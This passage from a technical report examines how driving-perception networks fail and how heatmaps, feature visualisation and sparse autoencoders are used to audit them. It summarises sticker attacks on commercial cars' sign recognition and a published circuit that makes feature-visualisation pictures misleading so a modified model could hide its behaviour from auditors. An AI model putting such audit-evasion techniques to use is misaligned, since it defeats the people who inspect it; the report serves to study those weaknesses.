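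In the most detailed recent test of detectors, *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of photographs and placed them in new scenes. The objects came from 30 classes, including vehicles, animals and furniture. Five detectors of different designs missed between 90% and 227% more objects than in the original photographs. They also produced fewer false detections, so they mainly failed to detect objects rather than mistaking them for something else. The increases are relative to each detector's usual number of misses, so a detector that normally misses 5% of objects would miss about 16% after a 227% rise.

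Zlotnikov and colleagues also examined why the objects went undetected. In scenes where an object rarely occurs, the share of objects for which a detector proposed any overlapping box, however low its score, fell by 22.5%. When there was a box, its score fell by only about 3%. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects, because a stop sign with no box is absent even from the detector's raw output.

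Cutting and pasting can leave traces that disrupt detection, so Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in unaltered photographs. They ranked more than 36,000 objects by how often each kind of object occurs in that kind of scene. In the least typical fifth, the detectors missed 29 to 66% more objects than in the middle fifth. This supports the view that context matters in ordinary pictures, but it is weaker evidence than the controlled edits because objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden. The detectors also missed 8 to 23% more objects in the most typical scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a detector learns narrow patterns for familiar scenes, such as an object's usual size or position, and becomes less reliable when a scene only partly matches them.

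Training on altered pictures can reduce the problem. Adding about 11,000 of them to one detector's training set reduced its misses on ordinary photographs by 9 to 21%, depending on the type of alteration. Some of the pictures had new backgrounds, and others had the object moved, resized or rotated.

Recognizing traffic signs may depend less on context than recognizing objects in general, because signs have a standard appearance. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated pictures of 82 types of German sign. One version of the training set showed each sign in its likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town, and the other showed signs in random surroundings. As expected, networks trained on the first version generally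 gave more weight to the background.

The effect on accuracy was tiny. When signs were viewed from the front in random surroundings, the largest network scored 99.80% after training with likely surroundings and 99.83% after training with random ones, or about 98 errors against 84 on the 49,200 test pictures. In likely surroundings, both versions scored close to 99.9%. The network had learned the shortcut, but the sign alone was almost always enough to get the right answer.

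The task was also easy, so the result may not apply to a real junction. Each picture was centred on one sign, so the network didn't have to find it, and the test left out rain, snow and fog. Context could matter more when the sign is small, dirty or half covered, because the sign itself then provides less information.

Sielemann and colleagues also found that networks that had to distinguish round, triangular and rectangular signs gave more weight to the background than networks trained on a single shape. The multi-shape networks probably needed the area just outside the sign to locate its edge. An engineer who treated all background use as a fault would therefore wrongly suspect a network that was using the background to identify the sign's shape.

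### Altered signs and commercial cars

The experiments so far tested networks on their own, but a car adds other software between the network and the driver. Wang and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by testing four consumer car models, not robotaxis, with a driver-assistance function that recognises signs and displays them to the driver. They chose the four from a list of five (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not disclose which four, under an agreement with the manufacturers.

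One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which makes five functions. Wang and colleagues chose three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including the 2018 stickers. They had no access to the cars' own networks, so they used each method with two research detectors, giving 30 combinations of method, detector and function. For each combination, they drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted the sign as hidden only if the car failed to display it when the driver needed it.

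The cars recognised every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also recognised every altered one. The other two both involved the same car's stop-sign function, which failed in all three runs of each. Overall, the altered signs prevented recognition in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on networks other than those the signs were designed for.

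Results varied widely around the average, and success against a research network poorly predicted which car would fail, or on which sign. The method with the highest reported success rate in the original papers, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars. The 2018 stickers had a reported success rate of only 18.9%, but one version defeated the vulnerable car's stop-sign function every time. The same car still recognised altered speed limit signs.

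The original papers mostly averaged over video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign, so 51.6% and 6.67% don't measure quite the same thing. Three runs are enough to detect a reliable failure but could miss an occasional one. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts all the cars sold by the five brands, including models the team didn't test.

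### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues investigated why so many altered signs failed to fool the cars, and found that some cars store a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When the researchers drove the cars past the sign's former position, three of the four still behaved as if it were there. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

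With such a memory, an altered sign stays hidden only if the network misses it at every moment when it could have registered the sign. Suppose there are n such moments, and the alteration works at each with probability p. If the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is:

p × p × ... × p = pⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this is about 12%. An alteration with a 90% chance of working at any given moment would therefore usually fail against the car as a whole.

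Memory has the opposite effect on a false sign, such as a poster that the network mistakes for a stop sign. One mistake is enough for the car to remember it. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 minus the chance of none:

1 - (1 - p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and n = 20, this is about 88%. The design makes the car less likely to miss real signs but more likely to register false ones.

Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version of these formulas, in which p varies with distance. The number of moments is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, divided by the distance the car travels in the time it needs to register the sign. The 2018 stickers had an average success rate of 56.8% per frame on the network they were designed for. The rate was nearly 100% beyond 20 metres but only 10% between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with a memory would probably register the sign. The formula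 gives a success rate of 6.6% for the whole approach.

Recognition at such a short distance might come too late, though. Wang and colleagues count an alteration to a stop sign as a failure if the car displays the sign at any point before passing it. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs more than 10 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard. If the car has to stop by itself, a sign it doesn't recognise until the last 10 metres could be as dangerous as one it never recognises.

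Speed also changes how many chances a car has to register a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 at 30 miles per hour. If a car needs one second to register a sign and p is 0.9, the formula gives the attack a success rate of about 9% at the lower speed and 68% at the higher one. The cars' good results on the car park roof may therefore overstate how well they would resist the same signs on a road. The size of the overstatement depends on how quickly each car registers a sign, and the tests established only that one second was enough.

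The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the probability of success at one moment does not depend on whether the previous moment was a success. Consecutive video frames show the same network the same sign in the same light and from almost the same angle. If the network misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Wang and colleagues multiply the rates without discussing this. The table compares independent moments with the opposite extreme, in which all 20 moments have the same outcome.

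| | Independent moments | Same outcome at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real sign, p = 0.9 | 12% | 90% |
| Creating a false sign, p = 0.1 | 88% | 10% |

Real approaches probably lie between these extremes, because the view changes as the car gets closer. If outcomes vary at all during an approach, memory makes real signs harder to hide and false signs easier to create, though the size of this effect is less certain.

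Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance either. The one car that didn't remember signs recognised all the altered signs it met, and the car that failed did remember them. The altered signs may not have matched the features that the other cars' networks had learned. That would fit the idea that many adversarial examples exploit quirks of particular networks, but nobody outside the companies can check this because the networks are secret.

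A network's odd features therefore don't always cause the car to fail. One missed frame does little harm if the car recognised the sign a second earlier. But a brief mistake that would hardly affect the network's average accuracy can stay in the car's memory until the car has passed the spot. Tests of the network alone can't show which will happen.

Another weakness of outside tests is that they reveal a dependence only if someone thinks to test for it. The car that failed recognised four of the six altered stop signs every time, so if Wang and colleagues had tried only those four, they would have had no evidence that it was vulnerable. No number of sticker tests would reveal that a driving model brakes at junctions because of the car ahead. Ordinary driving exposes cars to situations that no tester chose, but a rare combination of sign, light and background may not come up for a very long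 time.

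## Heatmaps that show where the network looked

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that, according to some calculation, influenced a particular output, so it needs less guesswork than a series of edits. It is the most common way to inspect a vision network. If a car missed a stop sign in front of trees, an engineer could use a heatmap to check whether the network had responded to the sign or to the leaves. Heatmaps are easy to read, but an incorrect one can look as convincing as a correct one.

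### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the best-known method. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which respond to parts of objects but still record roughly where those parts are. The engineer picks a class, such as "stop sign", and the calculation has three steps:

1. Backpropagation finds the gradient of the class score at every position of every feature map, meaning how much the raw score would change if that activation rose slightly. The average gradient over a map is the map's weight.
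2. The program multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results, position by position.
3. It replaces negative sums with zero.

In symbols, with y for the class score, Aₖ for feature map k and Z for the number of positions in a map:

αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU(α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + ...)

Suppose there are two maps, each with 2 by 2 positions. The first has an activation of 4 at top left, where the red face of the sign is, and a weight of 0.5. The second has an activation of 3 at bottom right and a weight of -1, so whatever it responds to counts against "stop sign". All other activations are zero. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 = 2 at top left and -1 × 3 = -3 at bottom right. The heatmap keeps only the positive value, so it looks the same as if the second map had been empty. An engineer investigating a low score would see the sign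 highlighted but not the evidence that lowered the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other objects, and because the heatmaps located objects less accurately when the values were kept. As a remedy, they also suggest flipping the sign of the gradients and computing a second heatmap. In the example, the weights become -0.5 and 1, the sums become -2 and 3, and the second heatmap shows only the bottom right.

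Averaging the gradients can also hide a feature map that matters. If a higher activation would raise the score at one position and lower it equally at another, the gradients average to zero and the feature map contributes nothing to the heatmap.

Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM by covering patches of 2,510 images and recording how far the network's score fell. Ranking the patches by this drop gave a correlation of 0.254 with Grad-CAM's ranking, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlations for the rival methods were between 0.168 and 0.220. Grad-CAM therefore agreed with the test better than its rivals did, but still only weakly.

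Heatmaps are harder to interpret for transformers because attention mixes information between image patches, so the activation at a highlighted patch of pole may come from the red face above it. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published methods, found that some describe their input only as a "feature map" or "activation", without identifying which part of the transformer it came from. The audit concludes that the choice of part affects whether a heatmap supports any claim about location.

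### Other ways to compute a heatmap

The simplest alternative is the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. It can mislead when the score has levelled off, because making a sign slightly redder then doesn't change the score, even if the network depends on red. Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline, often a black image, and brightening it in steps until it becomes the real image. The method averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the pixel's total change. For example, a pixel that rises from 0 to 200 with an average gradient of 0.001 gets a value of 0.2. The values add up to the difference between the scores of the real image and the baseline.

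Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of the preceding layer, then repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. The division follows fixed rules, which engineers have to adapt to each type of layer.

A heatmap can be made without access to the network's internals by covering parts of the image. A program slides a grey square across the image, runs the network at each position and records how far the score falls. This directly measures the effect on the output, but it takes many runs, and a grey square in front of a tree is an unusual input for the network.

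### Choosing a box and a score

With a detector, the engineer has to choose which box to explain, and whether to explain its label or its position. Grad-CAM's heatmap isn't always limited to the chosen box. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to the YOLOv3 detector and found that it highlighted all objects of similar categories. At a junction with two stop signs, such a heatmap could highlight both even if the engineer had chosen the box around only one.

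Their own method, D-RISE, covers random parts of the image and runs the detector on each masked copy. It then looks for the box most similar to the chosen one, and calculates:

similarity = overlap of the boxes × similarity of the class scores × confidence that the box contains any object

Suppose one mask hides the trees, and the best remaining box scores 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.81. Another hides the red face, and the best box scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. D-RISE adds up the masks, each weighted by its similarity score, so areas that were visible when the detector still found the object end up with high values. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for another detector. Newer methods are designed for particular detectors. *EIVE* (2026) explains one chosen object at a time in transformer-based detectors, and its tests include street scenes.

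A missed object has no box, so gradient methods have no detection to start from. With D-RISE, the engineer can draw the missing box by hand and ask which parts of the image support it. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the heatmap highlighted its straps. They suggest that in such cases the network recognised useful features but lost the object in a later step, such as the one that removes overlapping boxes. A heatmap with no relevant region would suggest that the network never learned the features.

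This works only if the detector produces at least a weak box in the right place. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that objects in unfamiliar scenes often had no overlapping box. If masking produced no suitable box either, every mask would get a weight of zero and the heatmap would be blank.

Heatmap studies usually leave out objects the detector missed. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) screened 6,000 annotated pedestrians from each of two driving datasets. Even at a confidence threshold of 0.001, the detector failed to match 27% of them in one dataset and 21% in the other. The study audited heatmaps only for pedestrians the detector had found, although a crash investigator would probably care more about the ones it missed.

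### Randomisation checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed, as a minimum requirement, that a heatmap explaining what a network learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise the training images and could only guess on new ones.

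Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these two methods barely changed when the network's weights were replaced with random ones. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training. On a stop sign, such a heatmap would trace the octagon and the letters regardless of what the network had learned.

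With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the heatmap after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once. A person judging by eye could easily mistake a heatmap from a broken network for a valid one.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that these results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed the test when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

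Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the weight check to three detectors and four gradient-based methods, none of them Grad-CAM. They scored by eye how much the heatmaps changed on 15 images. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5 with every method, while Faster R-CNN scored 1 with two methods and 5 with the others. They concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the heatmap method. The sample is small and the scoring subjective, but the results are good reason not to assume that a method validated on one detector will work on another.

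A heatmap that passes the checks may still be unfaithful. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to two convolutional networks that look for defects on wafers. The heatmaps highlighted a different region for each network, and those regions stayed largely the same across inputs. Such a heatmap depends on the weights, as the checks require, but gives little information about the input image.

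### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the network's output for the real input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the value it would have on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties, but the theorem does not cover Grad-CAM.

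Suppose three networks each compute a score from a sign's redness alone, measured from 0 to 1. All three give a score of 0 at the baseline redness of 0, and 0.5 at the actual sign's redness of 0.8. Completeness requires the method to give redness a value of 0.5 in all three. But at redness 0.9, the first network's score stays at 0.5, the second's falls to 0.4 and the third's rises to 0.6. An engineer can't tell from the value of 0.5 how repainting the sign slightly redder would change the score, because the value measures only the total change between the baseline and the actual sign.

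The theorem generalises this. Suppose an engineer uses the heatmap values to decide whether a network responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when it does, and specificity is the chance of answering no when it doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

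No rule for reading the values can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. Both quantities are worst cases over all possible networks, so a method could still work well on the networks that training produces. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on three image datasets and used each method to predict whether changing a single pixel would affect the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, as did plain gradients and two other local methods that the theorem doesn't cover.

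Few engineers need to know about a single pixel, though, and questions about whole regions may be easier to answer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard methods also fail for some very simple functions in which features act together, but it gives a positive result for methods that assign values to groups of features. For a stop sign, such a method would assign one value to the whole red face.

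Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network many times on altered inputs. In one example, an engineer wants to know whether a network responds to any of ten pixels in a watermark. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms. That many runs would be slow but feasible on a recorded image, and the method is the same kind of experiment as covering the sign and then the trees.

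### Masking tests on driving data

Most recent evaluations use a deletion test, which removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the heatmap, and records the detector's response after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the response should drop quickly, so a smaller area under the response curve is better.

Florez-Zela ran this test on 600 detected pedestrians, half from each dataset. D-RISE had an average area of 0.112, compared with 0.350 for EigenCAM, a faster method that doesn't target a particular object. Within each dataset, the area was smallest for the lowest-confidence detections, which might mean that heatmaps explain doubtful detections best.

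The test itself produces much of this pattern. A response that falls steadily from 0.8 to zero averages 0.4, while one that falls steadily from 0.2 to zero averages 0.1, even though the heatmap ranked the pixels just as well. The correlation between the starting response and the D-RISE result was 0.76.

When Florez-Zela compared only pedestrians with similar starting responses, D-RISE was still less faithful on the PIE dataset than on JAAD, by 0.034 to 0.048 across the middle of the range. The detector and heatmap method were the same for both datasets, so a method that passes in one city may do worse in another. Florez-Zela recommends validating heatmaps separately for each set of driving conditions before using them as safety evidence.

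The results of deletion tests also depend on details such as the size of the removed pieces and what replaces them, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes in a study of breast scans. A sign with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing part mattered.

For traffic signs, *Smaller is Better* (2025) compared gradient-based heatmaps from networks trained in different ways. Heatmaps from normally trained networks were consistently less faithful, and pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, improved them. The study concludes that heatmaps from normally trained networks aren't reliable enough to explain a prediction.

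Some evaluations measure only whether the heatmap points to the place a person would choose. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) did this for models that predict collisions from dashcam video. For two of the larger models, the hottest point fell inside the annotated danger region in 49.8% and 52.4% of clips, compared with 11.5% by chance. This measure is useful if a driver needs to know where to look, but it doesn't test faithfulness. If a model reacted to brake lights outside the marked region, a faithful heatmap would count as a miss.

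### Heatmaps on a dashboard

Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, put heatmaps into a research vehicle. They make each heatmap by averaging the attention weights that their transformer detector already computes across its layers. D-RISE would have been far too slow, and Grad-CAM needs an extra backward pass. A dashboard screen shows a human operator the detected objects, an estimate of the network's uncertainty and the heatmap laid over the scene. It also displays documents describing the model, its training data and its known limits.

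Attention weights don't always reflect what caused an output, so the team tested them on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, using a version of the detector with lidar and six cameras. They hid growing shares of the input, tracked overall detection quality, and measured the area under the resulting curve.

| Heatmap | Most important parts hidden first (lower is better) | Least important parts hidden first (higher is better) |
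|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 12.22 | 65.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.34 | 60.45 |
| Random order | 52.19 | 52.47 |

Attention maps clearly beat Grad-CAM and random order. But the test measured detection across the whole scene, and hiding the objects will ruin detection no matter which features the network uses to recognise them. A map that marked every vehicle and pedestrian would probably do well too. The heatmap also merges the attention of all objects above a confidence threshold, so an object the network missed contributes nothing to it.

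The team also rescaled the detector's confidence scores, which reduced the measured error between those scores and its actual success rate from 11.6 to 1.0. In the vehicle, the detector used only lidar and took 24.4 milliseconds per scan on average, which is fast enough for the system to run in real time. However, a lidar heatmap can show little about how a network processes the colour or lettering of a stop sign. Beemelmanns and colleagues report no experiment with operators, so there is no evidence yet that the display helps anyone notice a perception error sooner.

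### Finding gross errors

Defenders of heatmaps can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that an imperfect tool is worth using when it takes little computation. Grad-CAM needs only one run of the network and a partial backward pass, so a developer can check thousands of images for cases where the network relied on something absurd. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes two well-known cases, a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

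Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and a Grad-CAM heatmap showed that it was looking at faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. To correct this, the team added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

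Petsiuk and colleagues planted a similar error in a detector by putting a coloured dot at a top corner of every box around a stop sign or fire hydrant in the training images. On ordinary images, the detector's average precision for stop signs was about 13% lower in relative terms. When they moved the dot well away from a hydrant, the detector labelled a piece of background as a hydrant and the real hydrant as a bottle. D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot as the cause of the false hydrant detection. Averaging the heatmaps for all detected hydrants also showed a bright spot in the corner, which a developer could have noticed without knowing about the dot.

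This is good evidence that heatmaps can expose a shortcut that occupies its own place in the image. It is less clear whether they can do so when the cue is absent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a network to recognise sheep by an artificial patch, then applied Grad-CAM to a misclassified picture without the patch, and the heatmap didn't reveal the shortcut. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network with a planted marker whose Grad-CAM peak fell on the marker's position in 100% of marked images and 92% of unmarked ones. The textbook treats the second figure as evidence in Grad-CAM's favour, but a developer who saw only the unmarked images would find an empty spot highlighted and couldn't tell what the network had learned to look for there.

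### Where and what

If the heatmap for a detected stop sign is bright on the sign and dark on the trees, it is less likely that the network relied on the trees. But the heatmap doesn't show whether the colour, the outline or the lettering mattered, because all three are in the same place. Grad-CAM heatmaps are also coarse. In the VGG classifier, an image 224 pixels wide gets a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. A sign 32 pixels wide fills about four cells, and the top of the pole may share one with the lower rim. A sharper heatmap would separate the pole from the sign, but not the colour from the outline, because a pixel on the rim belongs to both the red area and the octagonal outline.

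*CASE* (2025) found that many activation-based methods produce nearly identical heatmaps for different classes. If the heatmaps for "stop sign" and "speed limit sign" highlight the same pixels, they can't explain why the network chose one label over the other.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a classifier reported an airliner with a score above 0.9999 and gave both animals scores of almost zero. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals. They present this as a strength of Grad-CAM, but it also shows that a heatmap can look right when the network's output is wrong. Similarly, if stickers on a stop sign made a network report a speed limit, its heatmap for "stop sign" could still look normal.

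To separate the possible causes, an engineer can change one property at a time while keeping the location the same. For example, they could make four copies of the image, one with a blue sign, one with a round sign, one with the letters erased and one without the pole, and compare the scores. If the score fell only for the blue sign, that would suggest the network relied on colour. Alternatively, researchers can compute a heatmap for a single entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead of for the whole class, but they need to know what that entry represents.

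## Attempts to read a network's internal units

A heatmap can't separate the colour of a stop sign from its outline, so an engineer who wants to do that has to find out what the network represents internally. Feature visualisation computes an image that activates one chosen unit as strongly as possible. Sparse autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues used on DINOv2, let engineers study the entries of a learned dictionary instead of units. Both methods have revealed features that nobody had thought to test for, but neither gives a complete list of what a network uses.

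### Computing a picture for a unit

In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. In feature visualisation, the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The program usually starts from random noise. Backpropagation calculates how the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and the program then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

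new pixel = old pixel + step size × slope of the activation

Each of the three rows in the edge filter from the first section is (-1, 0, 1), so the slope is -1 for every pixel in the left column and 1 for every pixel in the right column. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the steps darken the left column to 0 and brighten the right column to 255. The activation is then 3 × 255 = 765, compared with 450 at the edge of the stop sign, so the resulting picture is more extreme than the real edge. The middle column, a third of the picture, has a slope of zero, so it still contains the noise the program started with, which has nothing to do with the unit.

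For units deeper in a network, researchers add constraints that suppress noise and favour natural-looking images. These constraints make the images easier to recognise, but they also account for some of the images' appearance.

Unlike a heatmap, which applies to one image, these pictures are supposed to show what a unit responds to in general. If they were reliable, an engineer could compute one for each unit that feeds the "stop sign" score and check whether it shows octagons or plain red patches.

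### A unit with a misleading picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing what the unit does on relevant images. They showed that this is possible by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1, the classifier that contains the curve detectors. The circuit has six units:

- D, an existing unit that responds to donuts
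- F, an existing unit that responds to feathers
- E, an added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualisation
- B and C, added units that pass on or block the signals from D and F
- A, the deceptive unit, which adds up B and C

With k as a large constant, the circuit amounts to:

B = ReLU(D - k × E)

C = ReLU(F - k × (1 - E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 for the feather unit and D = 2 for the donut unit. E is 1 for photographs, so B is ReLU(2 - 100) = 0 and C is ReLU(8 - 0) = 8. A is therefore 8, the same as the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, which blocks C and makes A depend on D instead. Each step that raises A then makes the image look more like a donut, so the finished picture shows a donut even though A does not respond to donuts in photographs.

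E can easily distinguish the generated image from a photograph, because the image starts as noise and remains unlike a photograph at every step. It classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that visualizing each unit produced another unit's picture. E's occasional errors lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.146% to 68.744%. In another version, they replaced D with a filter set by hand, and the pictures showed the Mona Lisa.

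The team's second method needs no classifier. It adds units that output zero until their activation is unusually high, which works because feature visualisation usually produces much higher activations than photographs do. For example, if photographs never activate an added filter above 10, subtracting 10 before the ReLU step keeps its output at zero for every photograph. An optimised image that reaches 50 still produces an output of 40, which can dominate the visualisation. In one layer of ResNet-50, this method made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

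Both tricks require someone to modify the network. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to hide its model's behaviour from a regulator, but say they don't know whether this could become realistic. They conclude that outsiders shouldn't rely on feature visualisation to audit a model they did not train. A car company investigating its own network has little reason to fear such a trick, but it must consider whether an unmodified network might also process photographs and optimised images differently.

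### Photographs and optimised images in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues computed pictures for the last layer of an unmodified InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class, such as cats. They fed the pictures back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs. A good computed picture of a cat should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat.

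They measured similarity by rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from most to least active, and rescaled it:

score = (picture and photograph of the same class - photographs of different classes) ÷ (photographs of the same class - photographs of different classes)

Each term is an average similarity. If two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.5, photographs of a cat and an aeroplane have 0.3, and a cat picture and a cat photograph have 0.32, the score is (0.32 − 0.3) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. A score of 1 means the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does.

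The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in fine detail, which would explain low scores in the earliest layers. But the middle layers contain units for parts of objects, so a visualisation of a cat should have had more in common with a photograph of one there. The researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

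The evidence supports this for the last layer. It is weaker for units near the input, such as curve detectors, because the check didn't cover pictures optimised for those units, and such a picture passes through only a few layers before reaching them. The case for curve detectors also rested on evidence other than these pictures. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and they advise always looking at photographs that activate the unit as well.

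### The limits of knowing a maximum

Better constraints might produce pictures that pass this check, but the method would still have a mathematical limit. Geirhos and colleagues consider a person who knows which images activate a unit most and least, knows both activations, and tries to predict the unit's activation for any other image. Always guessing the midpoint of the two activations gives an error of at most half the range. The team proved that, for neural networks, no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the person knows that training minimised the network's error on its training data.

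A simple case shows why. Suppose a unit's activation depends only on how red an object is and how octagonal it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Here are two possible units:

unit 1 = 0.9 × red + 0.1 × octagonal

unit 2 = 0.1 × red + 0.9 × octagonal

Units 1 and 2 both reach their maximum of 1 for a red octagon and their minimum of 0 for something that is neither red nor octagonal, so feature visualisation gives identical pictures for both. But a round red shop sign activates unit 1 at 0.9 and unit 2 at only 0.1. The engineer therefore can't answer the question about colour and outline from the picture of a red octagon.

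The guarantee holds only for very simple units. If the activation is a linear function of a single input, two known points determine that function. If the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, and the person knows the maximum rate, they can at least use the two images to tell which extreme a new activation will be closer to.

Like the theorem about heatmaps, this one concerns the worst case. It proves that a different network with the same pictures exists, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. An engineer can also get more evidence, in this example by showing the network a round red sign. But that evidence comes from testing the network on a new input, and the picture only gives the engineer the idea for the test.

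### Sparse autoencoders

Feature visualisation examines one unit at a time, which is of limited use if features are spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder searches for the directions instead. It approximates a layer's activations as:

x ≈ Dz

Here x is the list of activations, and each column of the dictionary D is a direction in activation space. The list z has one number for each dictionary entry, and nearly all of them are zero. The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has units, because a layer may store extra features in superposition.

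A small network called the encoder computes z from x, and training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, averaged over many inputs:

loss = ‖x - Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second penalizes active entries, with weight λ. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

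The penalty matters because an approximation can match the activations exactly and still give the wrong features. Earlier in this report, "red" was the direction (1, 0), "octagon" was (-0.5, 0.866) and "foliage" was (-0.5, -0.866). A patch with red and an octagon but no foliage has activations (0.5, 0.866). The correct answer, z = (1, 1, 0), reproduces these exactly. So does z = (3, 3, 2), which wrongly includes foliage, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. The correct answer has the smaller penalty because its numbers add up to 2 rather than 8.

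The same penalty can also merge features. A single "red octagon" entry with the direction (0.5, 0.866) would reproduce the patch with z = 1, at half the penalty of two separate entries. If red and octagons nearly always occur together in the training images, as they do on stop signs, the merged entry gives a lower loss. An engineer would then find what looks like a stop-sign feature but couldn't tell from it whether the network depends on the colour or the outline.

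### Naming the entries

The directions that training produces have no names. Motzkus and Bernhard, who applied the technique to driving models, combine several ways of naming these entries. They retrieve the scenes in which an entry is most active and look for what those scenes have in common. They also group entries that tend to be active in the same scenes. Relevance propagation, restricted to one entry, gives a heatmap of the pixels that influenced it. Finally, they remove an input, such as one camera, and check which entries change.

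They warn that the heatmaps can be misleading, for example when a dictionary entry represents lighting or weather. They also say that a complete dictionary with a clear meaning for every entry is generally not feasible.

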